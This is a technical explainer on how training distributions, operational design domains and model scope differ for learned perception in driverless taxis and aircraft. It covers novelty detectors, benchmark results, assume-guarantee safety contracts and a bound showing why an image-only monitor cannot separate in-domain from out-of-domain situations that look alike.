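# Novel inputs and departures from the operational design domain in learned perception

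## What is the difference between a training distribution and an operational design domain?

A perception model is a program, usually a deep neural network, that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lane runs, which pixels belong to a pedestrian, or how far away the runway is. Developers train it by collecting sensor data, labeling it with the correct answers, and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. In machine learning theory, this data is modeled as a sample from a probability distribution called the training distribution.

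The operational design domain, or "the domain" for short, is the written set of conditions under which the vehicle carrying the model may operate, such as certain roads, hours and weather. The vehicle's makers and the authorities specify these conditions. The term arose in automated driving, and aviation has since adopted it for aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

An operational design domain is a set of situations in the world, while a training distribution is a distribution over sensor data, such as images or lidar scans. Their boundaries are easy to confuse because developers usually gather training data with the domain in mind. An image can be unlike anything in the training data even when every condition of the domain holds. A vehicle can also violate one of those conditions while its camera still produces images similar to thousands in the training set.

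### Situations, inputs and the sensor between them

Suppose that a regulator has approved a driverless taxi for one mapped district of a city, in daylight. A situation, written w, is the state of the world and of the vehicle at a given moment, whether or not the sensors register all of it. For the taxi it includes the street, the height of the sun, the wear on the brakes and the child behind the parked van. All possible situations together form the set W, and the domain D is the subset of W in which every stated condition holds:

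D = {w in W : the taxi is inside the district, and it is daylight}

One broken condition is enough to make a situation out-of-domain, and it makes no difference whether that situation is dangerous.

A sensor s turns the situation w into an input x = s(w), such as a camera image, with some noise in any real sensor. The model f computes its output f(x) from x alone. The image does not show coordinates, brake wear or what is behind the van. Many situations therefore produce the same image, or images too similar for any program to tell apart, so x does not in general determine w.

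The training distribution, P, is a distribution over inputs x. An input is novel, or out-of-distribution, if it is improbable under P or unlike the training inputs by some chosen measure. Novelty is therefore a property of x relative to the training data, while membership in the domain is a property of w relative to a specification, and either can change without the other. If the taxi's developers add ten million images of carnival processions to the training set, processions stop being novel but D stays the same. If the regulator moves the district boundary by one street, some situations enter or leave D even though the images of them don't change.

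Whether conditions fall inside an operational design domain is a yes-or-no question once somebody has defined the domain carefully, but novelty relative to a training distribution comes in degrees, and somebody has to choose where it starts. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a standard collection of small photographs and a network that labels 93.7% of them correctly. Brightening the photographs by a factor of two lowers the accuracy to 80.4%, a factor of three to 55.2% and a factor of four to 37.9%, but nothing in the data determines the factor at which the photographs leave the training distribution. Even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images enclose, because images have so many dimensions. Strictly, only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution,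 so researchers simply count the test set as in-distribution and another set of their choosing as out-of-distribution.

### The model scope

Whether the model's answer is right is a separate matter again. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope(f) = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for x. When the output is a position or a distance, "correct" has to mean "within a tolerance", and the scope shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They count a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two cover. Most applications require only 0.5, which would give the same network a larger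 scope.

The scope belongs to one particular model, so retraining changes it. Nobody can list everything in it, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. Of the three sets, it still matters most directly for safety, and it differs from the other two. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a cat brightened by a factor of four. Brightening images this much makes most of the network's answers wrong, but it still labels this one "cat". This is generalisation, because the input is novel and the output is correct. They also show an unaltered photograph of a frog that the network misclassifies, which is an in-distribution error.

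Dario and colleagues draw all three sets together by projecting them onto the space of inputs, where the domain becomes the set of images that comply with its conditions. They place both the training distribution and the scope inside the domain, and acknowledge that this is a choice. They write that the training distribution and the domain are unrelated in theory, but that they draw one inside the other because safety authorities recommend collecting data to represent the domain. They omit inputs outside the domain that the model would handle correctly, because such inputs should never reach it. After the projection, a situation inside the domain and one outside it may produce the same image, and the aircraft's recorded position is needed to tell them apart.

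Their own data depart considerably from the nested drawing. They use LARD, a public dataset with 12,212 synthetic training images of runways. They specify the domain largely through a "landing cone", which limits the aircraft to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and to a vertical path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with similar limits on lateral angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, satisfy those limits, and the authors removed the other 4,344 before training. If a developer had kept them, more than a third of the training distribution would have been outside the domain, and a perfectly familiar image would have been poor evidence that the aircraft was inside it. The count is approximate because the authors checked only the cone. The images carry no record of weather, which the written domain also restricts.

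### Four cases

Suppose the developers trained the taxi's model on clear days in the district. An input can then be familiar or novel relative to the training data, and inside or outside the operational design domain, which gives four combinations.

| Situation | Input, against the training data | Situation, against the domain | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street in the district at noon | Familiar | Inside | None |
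| Parade float in the district at noon | Novel | Inside | None |
| Ordinary street one block beyond the boundary at noon | Familiar | Outside | District |
| Snowstorm in the district at night | Novel | Outside | Daylight |

The two middle rows cause trouble because they are the only ones where a test of novelty and a test of membership in the operational design domain disagree. A developer who tried a monitor only on ordinary noons and night-time snowstorms, the first and last rows, could not tell which of the two properties it responds to.

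The situation in the last row is outside the domain because it happens at night. The approval has no condition about snow, so a snowstorm at noon in the district would be inside the domain. That omission may be a drafting mistake, but until somebody amends the specification, the noon storm is a novel input from an in-domain situation, like the float.

The table has no column for the model scope because neither of the other two columns determines it. The model may classify the float as a large vehicle, which is good enough for stopping, or as part of the road. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) give a similar real case in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. When electric scooters appeared in cities, many detection datasets contained none, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. They also note that if a network mistakes an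 unknown road sign requiring a stop for a different sign that also requires one, its output is wrong but the vehicle still behaves correctly. Conversely, the model can miss a pedestrian in the shade of an awning on the ordinary street at noon.

Two kinds of monitor correspond to the two middle columns. A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A domain monitor checks at runtime whether the stated conditions hold, which often requires data beyond the camera's, such as a satellite position. An ideal novelty detector would accept exactly the in-distribution inputs, and an ideal domain monitor would accept exactly the situations in D. A monitor that accepted exactly the inputs in the scope would be a third kind, and it would differ for every model.

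Engineers grade a monitor by its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases that it rejects, and its miss rate, the share of unacceptable cases that it accepts. Both rates depend on what counts as acceptable. An alarm on the parade float is correct if the monitor is meant to find novel inputs, but false if it is meant to find departures from the domain. If the monitor is meant to catch the model's errors, the alarm is correct only if the model's output for the float was wrong. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluators were testing for novel inputs, departures from the domain, or model errors.

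### Who defines the domain, and for what

For driving, the common reference is the 2021 edition of J3016, a standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). As Abrecht and colleagues quote it, the domain consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". The definition lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". A motorway function can therefore require a central barrier and exclude cyclists. The taxi's domain is restricted by geography and time of day. These are all features of the world that a person can name, and the definition does not mention sensors or data.

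In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the SAE wording in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, and split the concept in two. The operational domain applies to the whole system and follows from how its operators intend to use it, while the operational design domain applies to the machine learning component inside. EASA made the split because conditions written for a whole aircraft system lack the detail that engineers need to choose and check data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, a 2023 paper on this allocation, describes the same step as engineers passing operating conditions down along with functions from the system to its parts, so that each layer containing machine learning has its own domain.

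A test aircraft of the German Aerospace Center shows what the split amounts to. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone in the role of an air taxi, with a network that looks for people on the landing site. They set these limits, among others:

| Parameter | Operational domain (aircraft) | Operational design domain (network) |
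|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

At 70 metres, the drone is within its flight limits but outside the network's range, which is narrower because a person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels. Torens and colleagues set the values using the available training data and engineering judgment, so in this case the training data helped to shape the domain. The limits still apply to altitude, speed and angle, which instruments can measure without using the images.

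EASA's definition for the component has an element that SAE's lacks. The domain comprises the operating parameters "together with the range and distribution" within which the component is designed to operate. The definition also accounts for dependencies, so the permitted range of one parameter may vary with the value of another. The word "distribution" brings the domain closer to the vocabulary of machine learning, but a distribution describes how often things happen over many flights. A single moment of flight can therefore fall outside a range but cannot depart from a distribution. A taxi that drove only in the last half hour of daylight would stay within its range on every trip and still fail to match any distribution that its developers had spread over the whole day. EASA's glossary fits this reading, since it defines an "outlier" as data outside the range of at least one parameter and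 the entry does not mention frequency.

The same glossary uses "novelty" in an unusual sense that can mislead readers from machine learning. It means data that lie inside the domain as written but would lie outside it if a missing parameter were added. The noon snowstorm is a novelty in EASA's sense if the taxi's engineers would have excluded snow had they thought of it, but the parade float may not be. This report calls both novel because both are unlike the training data.

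It is still unclear whether binding rules will keep the 2024 phrase "range and distribution". EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) described the notice as the agency's first regulatory proposal on the subject. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school lists the operational domain among the notice's main concerns. A Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". The paper thus still uses the system-level concept, but it mentions neither a separate domain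 for the component nor a distribution of operating parameters.

### A distribution over parameters is not one over pixels

Since EASA's definition contains the word "distribution", one might suppose that the domain, once fully written, amounts to the training distribution, or at least to the distribution from which the training data ought to come. Abrecht and colleagues keep two objects apart here. One is a distribution over properties of the world, such as weather, road features and traffic participants. The other is the distribution of the sensor data, over pixels or lidar points, and it is conditional on the first. If θ stands for the operating parameters of a situation, the relation is

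p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

A specification of the domain can set p(θ), such as how much driving takes place at each hour and on each type of street. It does not determine p(x | θ), the distribution of images when all the parameters have given values. Images of one street corner in the district, with the sun at one height and a clear sky, still vary with the parked cars, the clothes of passers-by, the posters and the wet patches on the ground. Adding parameters reduces this variation but never eliminates it. Even a colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels in each colour channel, allows about 10 to the power of 7,398 different images. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that a specification can only be a coarse, approximate description in terms that people use, and that determining all the relevant properties is impossible in practice.

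They recommend using the domain to plan data collection and letting the collection supply the detail that nobody specified. They therefore favour recordings from many real places over recordings from a test track, where incidental details hardly vary. The resulting training distribution depends on both the specification and accidents of collection, such as which weeks the recording cars were out and which camera they carried. The two distributions can also diverge later. For example, an ageing camera changes p(x | θ) while the taxi's hours and streets remain the same. EASA partly recognises this in its glossary, where it warns that data from a different time than the training data are "likely to be out of distribution", which, read strictly, includes next month's drives through the same district.

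### The contract

Developers state an operational design domain so that a safety argument can use it as an assumption. In formal verification, the standard form for such an argument is the assume-guarantee contract, a claim that a component meets a stated guarantee whenever a stated assumption holds. A vehicle with learned perception needs two of these contracts, linked in a chain.

- Perception: if w is in D, then the perception error e(w) is at most ε.
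- Control: if the perception error is at most ε, then the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

The error e(w) is the distance between the model's output f(s(w)) and the true value in the situation w. For the taxi, it might be the error in the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle, with ε set to half a metre. The controller's designers would then prove that the taxi brakes early enough even if every reading is half a metre too long. Together, the two contracts imply the claim the regulator wants, that the taxi is safe as long as it stays in D.

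In an open city, nobody can promise that the perception half will always hold. The workable version is that, given w is in D, the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This probability has no definite value until someone specifies how often each situation in D occurs, because a model that is weak in low sun fails more often in a taxi that works mostly in the late afternoon. The range in EASA's phrase therefore determines when the assumption holds, and the distribution supplies the weights for the probability.

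The training distribution P appears in neither contract. The guarantee covers both the ordinary street at noon and the parade float. If the model places the float three metres too far away, it still exceeds the bound inside the domain, even though the training data contained no floats. One block beyond the boundary, the guarantee no longer applies, although the model is probably as accurate as it was a minute earlier. The guarantee doesn't cover the snowstorm at night either, and there the outputs may well be bad.

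Developers estimate the error from test images, which they usually collect in much the same way as the training images, so they measure the error under a distribution close to P, while the contract is about D. Abrecht and colleagues hold that some gap between the sampled data and the domain will always remain, and that it is widest for rare events, which can matter as much as frequent ones if the harm is severe. EASA nevertheless expects an applicant to demonstrate that the domain is completely covered. Stefani and co-authors (2026) see a basic engineering gap here, because the domain is often just a list of conditions, which does not show how to demonstrate coverage. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds a gap one step earlier, because EASA makes both kinds of domain central to its assurance method but gives developers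 no further guidance on how to define them.

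## Why do novelty detectors flag inputs from inside the domain?

Developers fit a novelty detector to the training data, and the detector computes its score from the pixels or from values inside the perception model. The calculation does not use the domain's stated conditions, so the parade float would get the same score if the street were outside the taxi's approved district.

Some in-domain alarms follow from the threshold alone. A common convention is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out images from the same source as the training data. The detector then rejects the other 5%, even though they come from that same source. If the taxi scored one image a second and its drives resembled the held-out set, it would average three alarms a minute.

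### What the scores compute

The simplest detectors put limits on statistics of the whole image. Mean brightness B is the average of the n pixel values, and entropy H measures how evenly the pixels spread over the brightness levels:

B(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

H(x) = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Here qₖ is the share of pixels at brightness level k. With 256 levels, H runs from 0 bits for a uniformly grey image to 8 bits when every level is equally common. The detector raises an alarm when either statistic leaves the range the developers found in the training images. Low sun or a white lorry close ahead raises B, and an underpass lowers it. A blank wall that fills the view lowers H, while dappled shade tends to raise it. The taxi can encounter all of these conditions in daylight in its own district.

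Many detectors in the research literature work inside the perception network instead. The last layer before the output turns the image into a list of numbers, called features and written e(x), from which the network computes its answer. Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the nearest class in the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula, shown here with the sign reversed so that a higher score means a more novel input:

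M(x) = minⱼ (e(x) − μⱼ) C⁻¹ (e(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ

The vector μⱼ is the average of the training features for class j, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary, separately and together. C⁻¹ gives more weight to shifts in directions where the training data hardly varied. Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 and another, independent of it, has a variance of 0.01. A one-unit shift in the first adds 1 to the score, and a one-unit shift in the second adds 100. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer data that encounters people in winter clothing. If one of its features responds to heavy coats, that feature hardly varied in training, so the coats can raise the score sharply.

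Nearest-neighbour distance uses the same features without assuming any shape for the classes:

Nₖ(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the training image whose features are k-th closest to those of x. The score is higher where training images are sparse. With k set to 50, forty-nine photographs of parade floats in the training set might barely lower the score of a new one, because its fiftieth neighbour would still show something else.

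The energy score uses the logits, the raw numbers z₁ to z_K that the output layer assigns to the K classes before converting them to probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy score is high when no class receives a large logit. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −10, and logits of 4, 3 and 3 give about −4.6. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van can raise the energy because the network finds little evidence for any class. A tie between two large logits gives a slightly lower energy than a single large logit does, about −10.7 for logits of 10, 10 and 1. An older score, maximum softmax probability, does react to the tie. It is the probability of the most likely class, here about one half, and a low value is taken as a sign of novelty.

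Reconstruction error comes from a second network, an autoencoder. Its encoder g learns to compress each training image into a short code, and its decoder h learns to rebuild the image from the code:

R(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖²

Reconstruction error is high when an image contains structure that the code cannot represent. Novel objects often raise the error, but so do confetti, wet leaves and walls of posters, because they are full of fine detail. These detailed scenes may produce high errors even when the training set contains many of them.

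### Why a million images leave gaps

All of these scores depend on a finite sample, and a city has more combinations of ordinary features than any sample can contain. If a street scene is described by ten attributes, such as sun height, cloud, road surface and number of pedestrians, and each attribute has five bands, there are 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. A million training images can cover at most 10.2% of them, and only if no two images share a combination. If every image were equally likely to show any combination, a million images would cover about 9.7%, and developers would need about 163 million images on average to cover them all. An eleventh attribute would multiply the number of combinations by five.

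Real scenes are very unevenly distributed, so most of what the taxi meets is familiar, but it still often meets rare combinations of attributes. Suppose that for each attribute one band covers 80% of scenes and the other four cover 5% each, independently of the other attributes. About 3.3% of scenes then have five or more attributes outside their usual band. Each such combination occurs at most about once in ten million scenes, so a million training images probably contain no example of it. At one image a second, the taxi would meet two images with such combinations a minute on average.

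The calculation shows that in-domain inputs without a close match in the training data will keep arriving, but an empty combination does not by itself trigger an alarm. The ten attributes allow only 1,125 pairs of bands, which a million images would easily cover, so a detector whose features kept the attributes separate might give a low novelty score to a new combination of known bands.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the region a model has learned as an approximation of the domain that leaves part of the domain uncovered. Their example is a traffic sign so rare that only a few training images show it. Ferreira and colleagues add an overturned truck, and a dog crossing the road when the model has no class for dogs. Hodge and colleagues also list causes that can make an input novel on an ordinary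 street, such as a blurred camera or a worn camera mounting that starts to vibrate. The taxi's approval doesn't exclude any of these objects or camera faults.

### Where novelty begins

Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs step by step, and there is no natural point at which the photographs become novel. One could set a boundary by choosing a minimum accuracy for the network. A minimum of 90% would make the photographs novel by a brightness factor of two, where accuracy was about 80%, and a minimum of 75% only by a factor of three. Guérin and colleagues consider such a definition and grant that it removes the ambiguity. But it depends on the network, and because accuracy is measured over a set of images, it cannot determine whether a single camera frame is novel. Whether an image belongs to a new category can also be unclear. A dinosaur is plainly none of the ten categories in their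 dataset, CIFAR-10, but they doubt that the most strongly brightened photograph of a dog should keep the label "dog".

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes "semantic shift", the arrival of new categories, from "covariate shift", a change in other features while the categories stay the same, as when a system starts working at night. For a taxi trained on daytime data and approved for all hours, night-time images would be novel inputs from inside the domain.

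A benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades shifts in content and appearance by level instead of sorting images into two bins. The paper notes that snow or a beach may be background in one dataset and a labelled category in another. The line between content and appearance therefore depends on which labels a dataset uses.

### Density depends on how the data are expressed

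Probability may look like a way around these choices. A developer could estimate the density p(x) of the training distribution and call an input novel wherever the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even with a perfect estimate. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a new way of expressing the data stretches or squeezes the space. For an invertible re-expression z = f(x), the rule is

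p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the size of its determinant is the local stretch factor.

The effect appears even when the input is a single brightness value x, between 0 and 1, with density 0.5 + x. A bright value of 0.9 has density 1.4 and a dark value of 0.3 has density 0.8, so the dark value counts as more novel. If we store the square of the brightness instead, we have to divide each density by the stretch factor 2x, which gives 0.78 for the bright value and 1.33 for the dark one. The bright value now counts as more novel, although the squared values carry the same information as the originals.

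Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give inputs almost any ranking by density. They start with a strictly positive density p on a convex space and a continuous target score s that stays above some positive number. They keep every coordinate except the last, which they replace with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. This change stretches the space by a factor of p/s, so the density in the new coordinates is p divided by p/s, which equals s.

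They also built a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all shades of black and a few white. The black pixels spread over a colour volume a thousand times larger than that of the white pixels, so both have a density of about 0.001. A rarer shade of dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model would flag the grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, and accept the white ones.

Cameras are not designed to defeat detectors, so the proof does not predict how often a density score will fail on real streets. But developers who rank inputs by density still need a reason for preferring one representation, and they rarely give one. The numbers in an image file already depend on sensor tuning, downsampling and other processing that users of the data may not know about. Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in comparing p(x) with a second density for the inputs that the detector should catch.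 The stretch factor then cancels out of the ratio, but developers have to guess what novel inputs look like.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by a different argument, showing that a model that fits the training data perfectly can be a worse detector than one that fits it very badly. In their example, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with mean 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, but low density under a model centred far to the left separates the two groups better, because that model's density falls as x rises.

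### Tests that accept a changed appearance

Benchmarks long tested detectors on images that differed from the training data in both category and style. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) widened the set of images that a detector should accept. They trained a small network on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and used images of letters, among others, as novel inputs. The classic test counted only other MNIST digits as acceptable, while the full-spectrum test added photographed house numbers and digits from postal mail, since these still show the digits 0 to 9.

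They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel input a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The results for the letters were:

| Score | Classic test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Energy | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| SEM (their own score) | 99.5% | 96.7% |

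The energy score's 25.5% means that it ranks a valid digit as more novel than a letter in about three out of four comparisons. The classic test did not reveal this because a detector could pass it using style alone. Yang and colleagues scored 99.8% on the letters by modelling only the averages and standard deviations of the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. SEM divides the density of the top-layer features by the density of these style statistics to cancel the part that comes from style. It does less well on more distant material such as textures and scenes, where it averages 69.7%, because style is useful evidence there.

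The digits are a harsh test of false alarms, because a small network that has seen only clean handwriting probably misreads many house numbers, and an engineer who wants to catch errors would welcome those alarms. Yang and colleagues also tested a more practical case, a network that identifies Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its training images came from a single collection, and the acceptable test images included X-rays from the Hannover Medical School and one other source. With CT scans as the novel inputs, the energy score had an AUROC of 13.1%, which means it usually ranked an acceptable X-ray as more novel than a CT scan.

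Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, applied the full-spectrum test to ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They count three kinds of changed image as acceptable: 10,000 artificially corrupted photographs drawn from 15 corruption types at five severities, images of the same categories in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. They report that this setting is a significant challenge for all current methods.

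Even the standard test is hard at ImageNet scale when the new categories resemble the known ones. The energy score reaches an AUROC of 75.9%, nearest-neighbour distance 71.1% and Mahalanobis distance 55.4%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the same scores reached 87.6%, 90.6% and 84.2%. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the three on CIFAR-10 but fell behind the energy score on ImageNet, so the ranking of detectors on one dataset is weak evidence of their ranking on another.

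### Driving data from another place

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested three networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street image. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset recorded mostly in German cities. The detector used the network's class probabilities to compute a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel, and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. Henriksson and colleagues measured how many pixels each network could keep with a risk of at most 15%, where risk is one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions. The ranges below cover the three networks.

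| Test images | Overlap before rejection | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation set | 80–82% | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | under 1% |

The A2D2 result surprised the researchers because A2D2 images resemble Cityscapes images in layout and also come from a forward-facing camera. An operational design domain defined as German roads in daylight would include many of the A2D2 images.

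The networks also made more mistakes on the new data, so these rejections are not simply false alarms. The distance's AUROC for telling correct pixels from wrong ones fell too, from about 0.88 on the Cityscapes validation set to between 0.61 and 0.69 on A2D2. Some of the mistakes may come from the labels, because A2D2 divides certain classes more finely than Cityscapes, for instance by separating drivable cobblestone from normal street, and the study kept those labels as they were. Henriksson and colleagues also varied the threshold for each image to find the best performance. A moving car could not do this, so the detector would probably do worse on the road.

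### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that better scores of the same kind will not solve the problem. A classifier learns features that separate its known classes. Distance in those features indicates whether the network's representation is atypical, and the logits indicate how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

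Label uncertainty leads to alarms on ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that networks were considerably more uncertain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. When they tested how well logit-based scores separated these photographs from those in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a dataset of categories missing from ImageNet's standard label list, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The taxi's model could have the same problem at a busy crossing if, say, a person pushing a bicycle fits two of its classes.

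Feature distance has a different weakness. Only some directions in feature space help to recognise a given kind of novel input, but variation in all the others still adds to the distance. Li and colleagues used the novel images themselves to select the most useful directions, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. Directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others. A developer cannot make this selection without knowing what the taxi will meet.

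They also tested several popular remedies:

- Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy on valid images with a changed appearance by more than 10%.
- An extra "other" class worked only for inputs similar to its examples. A network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed on hamsters and mice.
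- Bayesian methods average over many plausible versions of a network and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. These became worse as the training data grew, because with enough data the plausible versions agree.

The detectors can still be useful despite these problems. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the energy score separated ImageNet from visually distant datasets with an AUROC of 89.5%, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes to improve detection. A detector's usefulness depends mainly on whether developers can say in advance which novel inputs matter. If they can, a detector fitted to those inputs may work well. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify these inputs in advance for autonomous driving, where they differ each time.

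They also see a conflict between robustness and novelty detection. Engineers design perception networks to give the same answer despite a shift in viewpoint or some sensor noise. The better they succeed, the harder it is to detect such changes from the network's output. For much of the variation inside a domain, a correct answer is more useful than an alarm.

### What counts as training data for a fine-tuned model

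Many vision models are now trained on two sets of data. Developers start with a backbone such as DINOv2, a network that has already learned general features from an internet-scale collection of images, and fine-tune it on their own recordings. If the backbone's training images include thousands of carnival processions and the taxi's recordings include none, the parade float is novel relative to the recordings but not to the backbone's training images.

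A feature-based detector would typically mix the two. The features e(x) come largely from the backbone, while the averages μⱼ and the covariance C come from the taxi's recordings. A weak backbone might place the float among the lorries, whereas a strong one might give floats their own region, far from every street in the recordings, and so raise the novelty score. Better pretraining could therefore make an in-domain alarm more likely while also making the model's output more accurate.

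Benchmarks define by convention which images are in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues normally evaluate networks trained only on the in-distribution images, but they make an exception for DINOv2 and CLIP, two large pretrained models. The ImageNet categories still define what is in-distribution for these models, even if their pretraining data included other categories. Li and colleagues tested the largest version of DINOv2 on ImageNet-OOD by training a simple classifier on features from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Even this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best ordinary novelty score did worse. DINOv2's training images probably included some of the "new" categories. If so, the test measures whether an image's category is on a list of labels more than whether the model has been trained on similar images.

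Any report of a fine-tuned model's false-alarm rate therefore needs to name the reference set. The taxi's developers can store their own recordings and show them to a regulator, but they may have no access to the data used to train the backbone. If they adopt a retrained backbone from the supplier, every feature-based score can change even though the recordings and the domain stay the same.

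## How can a situation outside the domain look familiar?

Suppose the taxi's approved district ends halfway along a terrace of identical houses, and the camera produces exactly the same image x in situation w₁, just before the boundary, and situation w₂, just after it. A deterministic monitor that receives only the image must give the same answer in both, so it either raises a false alarm at w₁ or misses the departure at w₂. More training images can change which error it makes, but it will still make one of them. Randomness doesn't help either. If the monitor raises an alarm on x with probability r, its chance of a false alarm at w₁ is r and its chance of a miss at w₂ is 1 − r, so the two add up to 1 whatever the value of r.

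Different scenes can look alike to a sensor, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning with incomplete information, attributes uncertainty about the state of the world to two sources: several states can give the same sensor reading, and noise can make one state give different readings. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) separates exact aliasing, where different scenes give the same noise-free reading, from a probabilistic form, where a reading is almost equally likely under either scene. Real cameras mostly produce the probabilistic form, because noise makes it very unlikely that two images match in every pixel.

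A vehicle can sometimes act well without knowing which situation it is in. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, proves that a rule that chooses an action from an observation alone can be right in every state exactly when, for each observation, all the states that produce it share at least one valid action. Slow driving might be safe on both sides of the taxi's boundary, but a domain monitor can only accept or raise an alarm. Accepting is correct only at w₁ and raising an alarm only at w₂, so the two situations share no correct response.

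### A bound on the two error rates

Most images from inside and outside a domain are neither identical nor completely different. Let P_in be the distribution of the inputs that the taxi receives inside its domain, and P_out the distribution of those it receives outside. Neither is the training distribution, which depends on what the developers collected. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs A:

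TV(P_in, P_out) = sup_A |P_in(A) − P_out(A)| = ½ ∫ |p_in(x) − p_out(x)| dx

Here p_in and p_out are the densities. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

Now take any monitor that receives only x, and let A be the set of inputs on which it raises an alarm. Its two error rates are

false-alarm rate = P_in(A)

miss rate = 1 − P_out(A)

Adding them gives

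false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [P_out(A) − P_in(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P_in, P_out)

The last step holds because the difference in brackets cannot exceed the largest difference over all sets. A randomized monitor is an average of deterministic ones, so the bound applies to it too.

*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) gives the lowest possible sum over all choices of A as exactly 1 − TV, which a monitor attains by raising an alarm wherever p_out is larger than p_in. This minimum equals the integral of the smaller of the two densities, as a short proof in *DOCTOR* (2021) shows. The integral is the overlap between the distributions, so a monitor can avoid both kinds of error only if the overlap is zero.

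With a distance of 0.1, the two rates must add up to at least 0.9. If the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the monitor misses at least 89% of departures. The following proportions produce exactly this case, assuming that terraced streets look the same on both sides of the boundary:

| What the image shows | Share of images inside | Share of images outside |
|---|---|---|
| Terraced street | 90% | 90% |
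| Tram line | 10% | 0% |
| Warehouses | 0% | 10% |

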